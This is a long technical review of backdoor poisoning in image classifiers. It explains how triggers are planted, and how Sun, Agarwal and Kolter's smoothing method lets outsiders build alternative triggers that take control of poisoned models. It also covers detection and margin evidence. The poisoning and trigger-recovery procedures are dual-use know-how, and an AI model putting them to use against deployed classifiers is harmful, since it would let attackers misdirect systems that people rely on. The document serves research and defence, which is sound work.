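# Are backdoored classifiers fundamentally broken? The robustness of poisoned models beyond their trigger

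## What would it mean for a backdoored classifier to be broken beyond its trigger?

A backdoored classifier is a machine-learning model that works normally on ordinary inputs but outputs a class chosen by an attacker, the target class, whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The learned response to the trigger is the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means tampering with a small part of the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on image classifiers, focusing on the risk to people who pay a cloud company to train a network or who download a trained one. One of its networks, trained to recognise American street signs, classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

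*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) disputes the usual view that only someone who knows the trigger can exploit a backdoored classifier, and that for everyone else it is as good as an honestly trained one. But "broken" can mean several things, and evidence that a classifier is broken in one sense is often not evidence that it is broken in the others.

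### Planting a backdoor

For example, an attacker might backdoor a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The attacker chooses "airplane" as the target class and picks 5 to 10% of the training images (2,500 to 5,000), a share called the poisoning rate. The attacker then paints a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each chosen image and changes its label to "airplane". The owner, unaware of this, trains the network as usual.

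Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the total loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write that total as the loss on untouched images plus the loss on poisoned ones, but the training algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two. The network reduces the first loss by learning to tell cats from trucks, and the second by learning to answer "airplane" whenever an image has a white square in the corner. The second task is much easier because the square always looks the same and always goes with the same label.

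Far fewer poisoned images are often enough. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) needed only 250, or 0.5% of CIFAR-10, to make a network misclassify about 90% of triggered images. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93%, the same as an unpoisoned model's. The baseline attack in *BaDExpert* (2023), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, uses the same 3-by-3 corner patch with a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

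Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of test images from the other nine classes that the model assigns to the target class once someone has applied the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the model, T applies the trigger to an image x, t is the target class and y is the true class.

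The condition y ≠ t, which excludes the target class's own images, can substantially change the measured success rate. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rates of triggers applied to clean classifiers, meaning models trained the same way on untampered data. The rates are about 10% with ten classes, 1% with a hundred and 0.5% with two hundred. These match the target class's share of each test set, which is what a classifier unaffected by the trigger would score if the count included the target class's own images. Without those images, an unaffected ten-class classifier with 80% accuracy should score nearer 2%.

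A trigger can also cause errors without sending anything to the target class, simply by covering part of the image. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) measured this effect on a clean network, whose accuracy fell from 81.4% on ordinary test images to 77.8% on triggered ones. The accuracy of a network poisoned in the style of BadNets fell from 81.2% to 10.1%.

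### Kinds of trigger and kinds of label

The white square is a patch trigger. A blended trigger is a faint second picture mixed into the whole image, so that the image x becomes (1 − α)x + ατ, where τ is the attacker's picture and α is a small weight. Warping triggers bend the image slightly without adding a pattern, and the usual example is the attack WaNet. Input-dependent triggers, as in the attack Input-Aware, differ from one image to the next.

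*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested all four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. It took its attack settings from *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark that also reports the accuracy of a clean classifier with the same architecture.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 93.65% | – |
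| Patch (BadNets) | 91.32% | 95.03% |
| Blended | 93.47% | 99.92% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 91.25% | 89.73% |
| Input-dependent (Input-Aware) | 90.67% | 98.26% |

An owner with no clean model for comparison would probably accept any of these networks. The patch attack lowers clean accuracy by a little over two points. Poisoning leaves fewer clean images for training, but that can hardly explain the whole drop, since the blended attack poisons just as many images and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points.

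Relabelling a cat as an airplane is dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who looks through the data may notice it. In clean-label poisoning, every label stays true because the attacker adds the trigger only to images that really show airplanes. The simplest version of this attack fails because the network can recognise the airplanes without relying on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. They then distorted the airplanes slightly before adding the trigger, which made the airplanes harder to recognise and the trigger the more reliable way to predict the label.

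Clean-label attacks can also be conspicuous because they lower accuracy on clean images. Wei and colleagues tested one that adds a faint wave pattern, again to 10% of CIFAR-10, which is every image in the target class. Clean accuracy dropped to 84.5%. We would expect roughly this drop if the network could not recognise unmarked images of the target class because it had seen none in training.

### Adversarial examples

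Unpoisoned networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, by optimisation against a model, so that the model misclassifies them. Gu and colleagues considered these "bugs in non-malicious models" and distinguished them from backdoors, which an attacker inserts deliberately.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, as measured by some norm. Under the L∞ norm, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness, a change people rarely notice.

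The standard method of finding adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It starts from a random point within the budget. The gradient of the loss shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse. The attack moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls the image back if the total change now exceeds the budget, and repeats:

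xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + a · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) ],

where L is the loss, θ the model's weights, a the step size and Π the pulling back. This version is untargeted, since any wrong class counts as a success. A targeted attack instead picks a class and steps in the direction that makes the model more confident of it.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each stage the trainer runs PGD against the current network and trains on the resulting images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum over a maximum,

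min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

so that the weights have to do well on the worst permitted change δ to each image.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the model's decision changes, which is the smallest budget at which an attack on it could succeed. Computing the margin exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, and a successful attack proves only that the margin is no bigger than the change it used. PGD computes a separate change for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single fixed change that causes misclassification on most inputs. Researchers had found universal perturbations in unpoisoned networks before the first work on backdoors.

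### The triggered image as an adversarial example

Sun and colleagues make the connection formally. Let B(x) be the image x with the trigger applied. If the model correctly classifies x as a but classifies B(x) as the target class b, then B(x) is a misclassified input near x, which makes it an adversarial example of size ‖B(x) − x‖, the distance between the two images. It differs from an ordinary adversarial example only in that the attacker chose the change first and then had the model fitted to it.

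The white-square, blended and WaNet triggers all make changes well outside the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The square alters only 9 of 1,024 pixels, but it can turn a black pixel white, which is an L∞ change of 1. A blended trigger with α = 0.1 changes values by up to 0.1, and Wei and colleagues measured an average L∞ size of 0.172 for the WaNet warp on CIFAR-10. The square is also too large in the L2 norm, though by a smaller factor. Painting it over a mid-grey corner changes 27 colour values by 0.5 each, for an L2 size of about 2.6, whereas changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives only 1.7.

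Robustness within a perturbation budget protects against triggers that fit inside that budget. Wei and colleagues prove that if the trigger's change is always a permitted perturbation, the attack success rate cannot exceed the share of images that some permitted perturbation can cause the model to misclassify. Tran and colleagues had made the same point about models robust to changes of size ε, but added that their own triggers fell outside any such range, since letting even one pixel take any value would require a very large ε.

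The converse inequality does not hold. A high attack success rate proves only that the model is vulnerable at the trigger's distance and in its direction. An undefended network is already vulnerable at much smaller distances without poisoning, so the formal identity is not evidence that poisoning has weakened anything. The poisoner has certainly added a universal perturbation, which occupies nine pixels and sends nearly every input to one chosen class.

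### Four claims, each with its own control

One meaning of "broken" is that outsiders can build alternative triggers, patterns other than the attacker's that also make a poisoned model assign inputs to the target class. Sun and colleagues claimed that an outsider can do this with the model and some test images, without the trigger or the training data. A fair test of this claim also runs the search for triggers on a clean classifier, because unpoisoned models can have natural backdoors, small patterns that work like triggers although nobody planted them. If the search succeeds as often on the clean model, its success reflects a property of classifiers in general rather than an effect of poisoning.

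Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a simple case in which the confusion is total. Their inputs come from two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. Let S be the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between them, in units of the clouds' spread. A clean classifier is then right with probability Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A trigger shifts an input by a distance A, in the same units, along a direction whose cosine with the line from the target class to the source class is ρ. With no poisoning at all, its success rate is

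Φ(−S − Aρ).

If the trigger is perpendicular to that line, ρ is zero and the "success rate" is just the ordinary error rate, about 2% when S = 2. If the trigger points towards the target class, ρ is negative, and with Aρ = −4 the rate is about 98% even on an unpoisoned model. Seddik and Seddik say that "this is not a backdoor". The same would be true of an alternative trigger that simply looks like an airplane.

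A broader claim is that poisoning makes ordinary inputs easier to misclassify because it shrinks the margins of images without a trigger, even in directions unrelated to the trigger. Clean accuracy cannot test this claim, since an image can move closer to the decision boundary and still be classified correctly. Clean accuracy is also insensitive to poisoning; in Seddik and Seddik's model, poisoning at a small rate π changes it only by an amount of order π². The control is the distribution of margins in clean classifiers, preferably several, because two networks trained on identical data from different random starting points will also differ a little.

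Adversarial perturbations could also push inputs toward the backdoor's target class. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, but if the target class is "airplane", a poisoned model might misclassify unusually many of the attacked images as airplanes. To test this, the rate should be compared with how often a clean classifier predicts the same class under the same attack. Comparing it with 11%, the share each of the nine wrong classes would get if errors were spread evenly, would be wrong because even clean networks make uneven errors. For example, they misclassify cats as dogs much more often than as trucks.

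The final claim is that the weakness remains after the trigger is removed. If the owner discovers the white square and retrains the network on triggered images with their true labels until the square no longer works, part of the backdoor may survive. The threat model in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is an attacker who can only send inputs to the repaired model and observe its outputs, and who uses those outputs to fit a perturbation to each image that revives the old behaviour. Perturbations fitted to single images also fool clean networks, so testing the claim requires running the same attack on a clean classifier for comparison. The clean classifier should first go through the same repair, since retraining on a small dataset may itself change a network's robustness.

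One of these claims can be true while another is false. A network might classify any image with a bright square in any corner as an airplane, giving outsiders many alternative triggers, yet have normal margins against small changes spread over the whole image. Or poisoning might roughen the decision boundary everywhere, so that all images became easier to misclassify, but not as airplanes in particular.

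### Why accuracy under attack is a poor measure

Comparing how many images a poisoned network and a clean one still classify correctly under PGD is a poor test of whether poisoning shrinks margins. Without defences, the clean network already fails on almost every image, so a result of 1% for the clean network and 0% for the poisoned one would be uninformative. Mądry and colleagues trained an undefended network to 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits. A single-step gradient attack, much weaker than PGD, reduced its accuracy to 6.4% at the budget they used for that dataset. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks do no better against full PGD at 8/255.

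Margins, the smallest changes needed to fool a network, can reveal differences that accuracy at a fixed attack size hides. Suppose the typical image needs a change of 1/255 to fool the clean network and half that to fool the poisoned one. Both networks score close to zero at 8/255, even though the poisoned one is weaker. Universal perturbations also make differences in accuracy easier to see, because clean networks withstand one fixed change applied to thousands of images better than changes tailored to each image.

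Adversarially trained models are another option. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, so poisoning could visibly raise or lower its accuracy under attack. But adversarial training may change how a network learns the trigger, and results for such a network might not hold for the undefended ones that most people use.

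## Can someone who does not know the trigger take control of a poisoned classifier?

Someone who does not know the trigger can usually take control of a poisoned classifier if the trigger is a small patch and they have the network's weights. Researchers working on defences found alternative triggers before Sun, Agarwal and Kolter presented them as a weakness. Those earlier experiments also help show how a clean classifier behaves under the same search.

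### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts from a geometric idea. A backdoor gives every image a shortcut to the target class, so the smallest single change that sends all images there can be no larger than the trigger. For any other class, the smallest such change should be much larger. The method therefore takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that sends nearly all images to it. The patch has a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose entries run from 0 to 1 and set how far the pattern covers each pixel:

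x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Gradient descent then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

L(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|,

where t is the class under examination, f the network, L the loss and |m| the sum of the mask's entries. The algorithm keeps adjusting the weight λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. If one class needs an abnormally small mask, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues measure this with an anomaly index, which is a mask's distance from the median mask size, scaled by how much the sizes typically vary. They treat a small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

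They tested six backdoored networks for recognising digits, traffic signs and faces, along with clean versions of each. Every backdoored network scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. The search was less reliable at identifying the target class. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, it flagged the target and 23 classes that had not been targeted.

The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the original triggers. In the four networks with BadNets-style poisoning, they appeared in the same place as the original white square and looked roughly like it, with a few pixels missing or off-colour. The other two networks had a different kind of backdoor, with a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. Their reconstructed patches looked different from the original triggers, appeared in a different part of the image and were much smaller,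 with a mask size of 311 against 3,481 for the original in one network and 574 against 3,598 in the other.

Wang and colleagues defined a backdoor as producing unexpected behaviour "if and only if a specific trigger is added to an input", but their own results contradict the "only if". They also measured the average activation of the 1% of neurons most relevant to the backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, it was 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed patch and 304 with the original trigger. In the two networks where the reconstructed patch looked different from the original trigger, it activated these neurons only about half as strongly, so such patches may not work in quite the same way. Later research has compared the two in more detail.

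The search aims for 99% success on every class, in both clean and poisoned networks. With a large enough mask, it can find a patch that sends almost every input to a class that no backdoor targets, so finding such a patch does not prove poisoning. Poisoning allows a smaller patch to reach the same success rate.

### From one trigger to many

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, ran this kind of search repeatedly from different random starts on one CIFAR-10 network with a 3-by-3 trigger. The patches it found varied widely and formed a continuous set, and many had higher success rates than the attacker's trigger. Qiao and colleagues concluded that a network generalises from the trigger during training, much as it generalises from pictures of cats.

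Their method, MESA (short for max-entropy staircase approximator), tries to capture the whole set. It trains a small generator network to turn random noise into triggers by minimising

max(0, β − s) − α · H,

where s measures how strongly the generated triggers push images to the target class, β is a threshold, H estimates how varied the triggers are, and α sets the importance of variety. The first term penalises triggers that fall short of the threshold. The second spreads the generator's output over as many different patches as possible. Several generators with different thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, together approximate the distribution in steps. The user needs the network, some test images and the approximate size of the trigger.

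A 3-by-3 grid has 512 black-and-white patterns, or 51 if rotations, reflections and negatives of the same pattern are counted once. Qiao and colleagues trained a backdoored network for each of the 51, with a poisoning rate of 1%. In every network, MESA's triggers for the true target class had an average success rate above 94.3%. For the other nine classes, the average stayed below 5.8%. This suggests that nine pixels are normally too few to move CIFAR-10 images into a chosen class, although the comparison was made within poisoned networks.

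The attacker would not expect some of the alternative triggers. A network with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the checkerboard's negative and to patterns in between. This variety made backdoors harder to remove. When Qiao and colleagues retrained networks to ignore a single reconstructed patch, the original trigger's success rate afterwards ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. Retraining on patches from the whole distribution reduced this to between 1.2% and 5.9%.

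### From defence to attack

By 2020, researchers already knew that a patch-poisoned network responds to patterns other than the attacker's. Sun and colleagues asked what a hostile person could do by searching for such patterns. Their outsider has only the classifier and some test images, and wants a fixed patch that, like the original attacker's, sends other people's images to the target class.

Sun and colleagues describe their method as breaking backdoored classifiers, though they could also have presented it as a defence, since a user who finds a working patch learns that the model is poisoned. They chose this framing because the poisoner has to commit first, and anyone who receives the model can then study it for as long as they like. With ordinary adversarial examples, the defender commits to a model first and attackers adapt to it. On this view, the poisoner has to show that a backdoor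 can survive inspection, a challenge that cryptographers have since taken up.

Anyone with the weights can already fool a clean, undefended network by running PGD on each image. A patch is more convenient because it works on many images without further computation, and in principle someone could print it and stick it on an object. So the extra danger from poisoning depends on how much easier it makes finding a small, reusable patch.

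### Making the gradients legible

The simplest approach would be to run PGD on the poisoned classifier, but against an ordinary network PGD usually produces something like faint static, in which a person can see nothing useful. If an attacker instead pushes an image towards another class on a network that resists adversarial examples, recognisable features of that class appear. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. They first saw it in adversarially trained networks, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in smoothed networks too.

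Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[ f(x + δ) = c ], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here δ is random Gaussian noise and σ is its strength. A plausible reason this makes gradients legible is that the noise obscures very fine details, so they cannot affect the vote. Averaging over noisy copies cancels the parts of the gradient that depend on those details and keeps the parts that depend on broad areas of colour and shape, which people can see.

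Unfortunately, a network that has never trained on noisy images can't classify them. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and got an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing. Retraining it on noisy images would help, but an outsider who wants to study the poisoned network can't afford to change it. Their solution is to put a denoiser D, a second network that removes noise, in front of the first:

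g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[ f(D(x + δ)) = c ].

The classifier f does not change. In the simplest version, the denoiser D learns from unlabelled clean images by minimising the average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖², the squared difference between the cleaned-up image and the original. With a denoiser, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose to 72% or 81%, depending on which denoiser was used. Sun and colleagues used a public denoiser that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes more recent versions of the technique, which use a diffusion model as the denoiser.

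Salman and colleagues designed denoised smoothing as a defence with a mathematical guarantee. If the leading class wins a share pA of the votes and the runner-up a share pB, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The attack on poisoned models makes no use of this guarantee. With σ = 1, the setting that Sun and colleagues used, even a class that wins by 99% to 1% is safe only up to a distance of about 2.3, and they moved their images by 20 or more. All they needed from smoothing was a gradient that people could read.

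### From coloured blotch to patch

Sun and colleagues' worked example is a network that distinguishes pandas from airplanes, with airplane as the target class. The trigger is a 30-by-30-pixel square of random colours, which covers a little under 2% of a standard 224-by-224 image. They ran PGD on a smoothed version of the network for 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 16 noisy copies at each step. The attack was untargeted, so they didn't need to know which class the poisoner had chosen. They used L2 budgets of 20 and 60. A budget of 60, spread evenly over the image, would change each colour value by about 15% of its range, so the changes were easy to see.

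The altered panda images had dense blotches of colour unrelated to pandas or airplanes, and the larger budget made the colours more saturated. The same procedure produced far fewer blotches when applied to a clean classifier. The blotches looked much the same when Sun and colleagues trained networks with the trigger always in the centre or always in one particular corner.

A person then turns a blotch into a patch, either by painting a new square with the blotch's main colours or by cropping a square that contains it. The person pastes the patch onto other test images and checks how the original network, without smoothing, classifies them. A patch made from one image often works on most of the others.

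The adversarial images also reveal the target class. In one five-class network, every adversarial image with a clear blotch was classified as class 2, the target. Images from another class developed dense black areas, but Sun and colleagues judged that these imitated normal features of the class the network now predicted. They noted that a quick test with a patch would settle the question.

They defend the human step by arguing that a poisoner could design a trigger to fool an automatic selector, while a person is harder to fool and needs little time compared with training the network. However, the results depend on that person's judgement and patience, and other people may not pick the same patches. The follow-up *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) removes the human step. It optimises a trigger directly against the smoothed classifier, starting from a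 single image, and reaches success rates close to 100% on backdoored ImageNet networks. Its reconstructions closely resemble the true triggers, whereas the earlier work stressed that alternatives can "look entirely different". Both findings can hold if many patterns work and a direct search tends to end up near the one used in training.

### How well the patches worked

Sun and colleagues poisoned ImageNet classifiers with BadNets, the clean-label attack, and the hidden-trigger attack, the last two of which leave the labels of the poisoned images correct. For each classifier, Sun and colleagues show eight alternative patches, all the same size as the original trigger and placed at random positions.

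| Attack | Classes | Original trigger | Best alternative | Range of the eight alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 64.60–98.80% |
| Hidden-trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 73.40–99.80% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 65.80–93.80% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 65.90–89.20% |
| Hidden-trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 35.75–82.30% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 43.25–67.90% |
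| BadNets | 10 | 59.71% | 70.78% | 48.22–70.78% |

The best alternative beats the original trigger in every row, but the comparison favors the method because it sets the best of eight patches against a single trigger and picks that best patch using the same test images. Of all 56 patches, 23 beat the original. The test sets are also small. The two-class networks had only 50 test images each, so the gaps in the first three rows are two to four images. The five-class networks had 200, and the BadNets gap of 16.6 points there is about 33 images, which is hard to attribute to chance.

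Whether an outsider can beat the original trigger matters little. A patch that works half the time would be enough for someone who wants to misuse the model, and most of these patches work more often than that.

In the revised version of the paper, Sun and colleagues also report that their method is more scalable and efficient than earlier work on modelling trigger distributions, which is MESA's approach. The size of the search may explain much of the difference. A 3-by-3 colour patch has 27 values to set, while a 30-by-30 patch has 2,700, and MESA's creators had tested it only on 3-by-3 patches.

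Sun and colleagues trained another panda-and-airplane network with a less garish trigger, in black and white, colours that already occur in pandas. The adversarial images showed no obvious blotches, but their black areas tended to have straight vertical or horizontal edges. The researchers raised the budget to 100 and cropped two noisy patches that looked nothing like the trigger. These patches succeeded on 88.60% and 83.00% of images, compared with 75.80% for the original trigger. So the method doesn't depend on bright colours, although this was a single network with only two classes.

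The way Sun and colleagues trained the networks may have made the attack easier. For BadNets and the hidden-trigger attack, they took AlexNet, a 2012 architecture, already trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer. Such a network can't develop a new detector for the trigger, so it has to rely on general features learned before the poisoning, such as colours and textures. Any patch that shares those features is likely to activate the backdoor. The networks were also heavily poisoned. The five-class BadNets network needed 1,000 poisoned images alongside roughly 4,000 clean ones, and even then its trigger worked less than three-quarters of the time. The fully trained CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section responded to their triggers far more reliably, sometimes with a poisoning rate below 1%. For the clean-label attack, they used a newer architecture, ResNet, but had to start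 from an adversarially trained network to implant the backdoor.

### Networks that others had poisoned

TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned classifiers for testing defences, gives a fairer test because Sun and colleagues neither trained these networks nor knew their triggers. The images show artificial signs in front of backgrounds. The researchers did not know the triggers' exact shapes, so they kept the patch settings from ImageNet and placed each patch near the centre, over the sign. This partly answers an objection to the ImageNet results, where the outsider had the advantage of a patch of exactly the right size.

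Ten poisoned networks were each attacked with two patches, one made from colours and one made by cropping. The better patch worked on at least 83.5% of images for every network, and on all images for six of them. The weaker patch sometimes did much worse, working on as few as 31.5% of images.

### What happens to clean classifiers

Sun and colleagues put clean networks through the same procedure. A clean network has no target class, so they recorded the share of images it misclassified as any wrong class, which makes the control stricter. Eight patches from a five-class ImageNet network produced error rates between 0.96% and 8.04%, and another eight on a two-class network produced between 1.00% and 1.30%. The least effective patch on a poisoned ImageNet network reached 35.75%, more than four times the highest rate on a clean network.

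The results for the two clean TrojAI networks are less clear. Their error rates with patches were 21.4% and 26% for one and 40% and 42% for the other. Some of these errors may come from covering the sign, and testing a plain grey square in the same position would have shown how many. But the weakest patch on a poisoned network reached only 31.5%, less than either patch on the second clean network, so a moderately successful patch is poor evidence of a backdoor on this dataset.

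Two clean ImageNet networks are too few to match every combination of architecture and number of classes among the poisoned ones. More importantly, when a hand-made patch fails on a clean network, the reason may be that no patch of that size works or that the method is bad at finding one. Sun and colleagues concede in the appendix to their 2021 workshop version that adversarial patches exist for "virtually any (non-robust) classifier", and they describe the difference between poisoned and clean classifiers as largely "a matter of degree". One could measure that degree by optimising a 30-by-30 patch directly against the clean network and comparing its success rate with that of the same optimisation on the poisoned one.

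Wang and colleagues made nearly the same comparison on other datasets, optimising a patch for every class in both clean and poisoned networks. In all six poisoned networks, the patch for the target class was abnormally small, while no class in the clean networks stood out enough to be flagged. Together with MESA's failure on the nine untargeted classes, this supports the view that poisoning makes small patches easier to find. It also makes it less likely that the clean ImageNet networks resisted patches only because the hand-made method was weak.

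### Can other people do it?

Because a method that relies on human judgement may work only for its inventors, Sun and colleagues built an interactive tool that shows adversarial images and lets the user make patches from them and test them. In a very small study, five people each labelled 50 TrojAI networks as clean or poisoned. Two used the smoothing method and scored 94% and 90%. Two used the same tool with adversarial images of the unsmoothed network and scored 66% and 82%. The fifth scored 54% with only ten labelled examples and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output.

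The gap between the first two pairs of scores is the most direct evidence that smoothing is worth the effort, but there were only two people on each side, so the exact figures could easily change.

Sun and colleagues asked the participants who had the tool to mark a network as poisoned if a patch they had made themselves worked on it. Scores of 94% and 90% therefore suggest that patches made with smoothing usually worked on poisoned networks and failed on clean ones. This is a better comparison with clean networks than the researchers' own test on a handful of them, because other people did the searching and had to work out for themselves which networks were poisoned. A more determined search might still succeed on the clean networks. The study also covers only TrojAI, where the images are synthetic and the patch sits on top of the object the network has to recognise.

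### Does this make the classifier "fundamentally broken"?

The experiments make a good case that someone with the weights, a few test images and some patience can take control of a network with a patch backdoor. The paper's title makes a broader claim, and Sun and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as a 'secret' backdoor", but all their triggers on ImageNet were square patches. A blended or warping trigger changes the whole image, so there may be no blotch to crop. The smoothing could also hide such a trigger, since noise and denoising tend to erase faint or fine changes. The method also requires the classifier's gradients, so "anyone with access to the classifier" can't include a customer who can only send images to an online service and read the answers. That customer would need a different method.

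The paper's wording became more cautious between versions, although the title stayed the same. In the abstract of the 2021 workshop version, Sun and colleagues call the usual view of backdoors "fundamentally incorrect" and say that anyone with the classifier can construct triggers "as effective or more so". In the October 2021 revision, they call that view just "incorrect", describe their method as a "human-in-the-loop attack" and promise "multiple effective alternative triggers", without saying that these match the original. The later wording is more accurate, since fewer than half the patches in the ImageNet experiments beat the attacker's own.

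"Fundamentally broken" also suggests damage beyond patches, such as ordinary images lying closer to the decision boundary than they would in a clean network. Sun and colleagues do not measure that distance. Their large-budget attacks can't reveal it either, because an L2 change of 20 or 60 is many times larger than what it takes to fool an undefended network, poisoned or clean.

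## Does poisoning make ordinary inputs easier to misclassify?

Poisoning often makes ordinary images somewhat easier to misclassify, but the effect varies greatly in size, and some poisoned networks have larger margins than clean ones. Few researchers have measured margins directly. Most of the evidence comes from work on backdoor detectors, which need a reliable difference between poisoned and clean networks but not a large one.

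### Average margins

Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) made the broadest direct measurement in *Odyssey*. They trained 3,460 networks, about half of them clean, on CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. The poisoned networks covered 47 kinds of patch trigger, usually in random positions, with poisoning rates of 15 to 20%. They kept a poisoned network only if its accuracy on ordinary images was close to a clean network's. They also measured the networks in round 0 of TrojAI.

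They estimated margins with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the shortest route out of an image's current class. For a classifier with two classes and a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, the distance from an image x to the boundary is exactly

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A neural network's boundaries curve, so DeepFool treats them as flat near the image, takes a step and repeats. Suppose the network currently assigns the image to class k. For every other class j, the algorithm computes the gap between the two scores, mⱼ = Mⱼ(x) − Mₖ(x), and the gradient of that gap, nⱼ. The estimated distance to class j is |mⱼ| / ‖nⱼ‖. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest estimate, moves the image by

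(|mₗ| / ‖nₗ‖²) · nₗ,

and continues until the network's answer changes. The length of all the steps added together, as vectors, is the estimated margin. It is an upper limit on the true one.

Edraki and colleagues averaged this distance over each network's validation images:

| Dataset | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
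| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |

In a many-to-one attack, every triggered image gets the same target class, as in the white-square example. These attacks lowered the average margin on all four datasets, by 40% on TrojAI, 20% on MNIST, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and less than 3% on CIFAR-10.

In a many-to-many attack, the new label depends on the true one, so cat images with the trigger might be labelled as dogs, and dog images as frogs. Mixed attacks combine the two schemes and leave the labels of some triggered images correct. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of attack raised the average margin by about 6%. Edraki and colleagues suggest that the triggered images act as a regulariser, which is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting the data too closely. This is plausible, because the network must still recognise the cat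 in a triggered image to give it the label the attacker chose. But it doesn't explain why all three kinds of attack lowered the margin on MNIST.

Another possible explanation is the background noise that Edraki and colleagues added to the training images of poisoned networks so that nothing would set off the backdoor by accident. They note that this noise also makes the networks more robust, so if the clean networks didn't receive it, it could have raised the poisoned networks' margins and hidden some of the damage from poisoning. The averages also pool several architectures and have no measure of spread. A slightly different mix of networks in the two groups could easily produce a drop of 3%, though a drop of 40% would be hard to explain that way.

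### One change that fools many images

The differences are clearer for universal perturbations. For each image, DeepFool finds the distance and direction to the nearest decision boundary. Edraki and colleagues collected these directions from hundreds of images per class and found them more closely aligned in poisoned networks. An attacker could therefore use a single perturbation to cause many different images to be misclassified.

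Their detector tests this. It computes a shared direction from 40 images per class, scales it to a fixed length and adds it to the remaining validation images. If at least half of them are then misclassified, the detector labels the network poisoned. On CIFAR-10, this happened for 96.1% of networks with many-to-one backdoors and 0.5% of clean networks.

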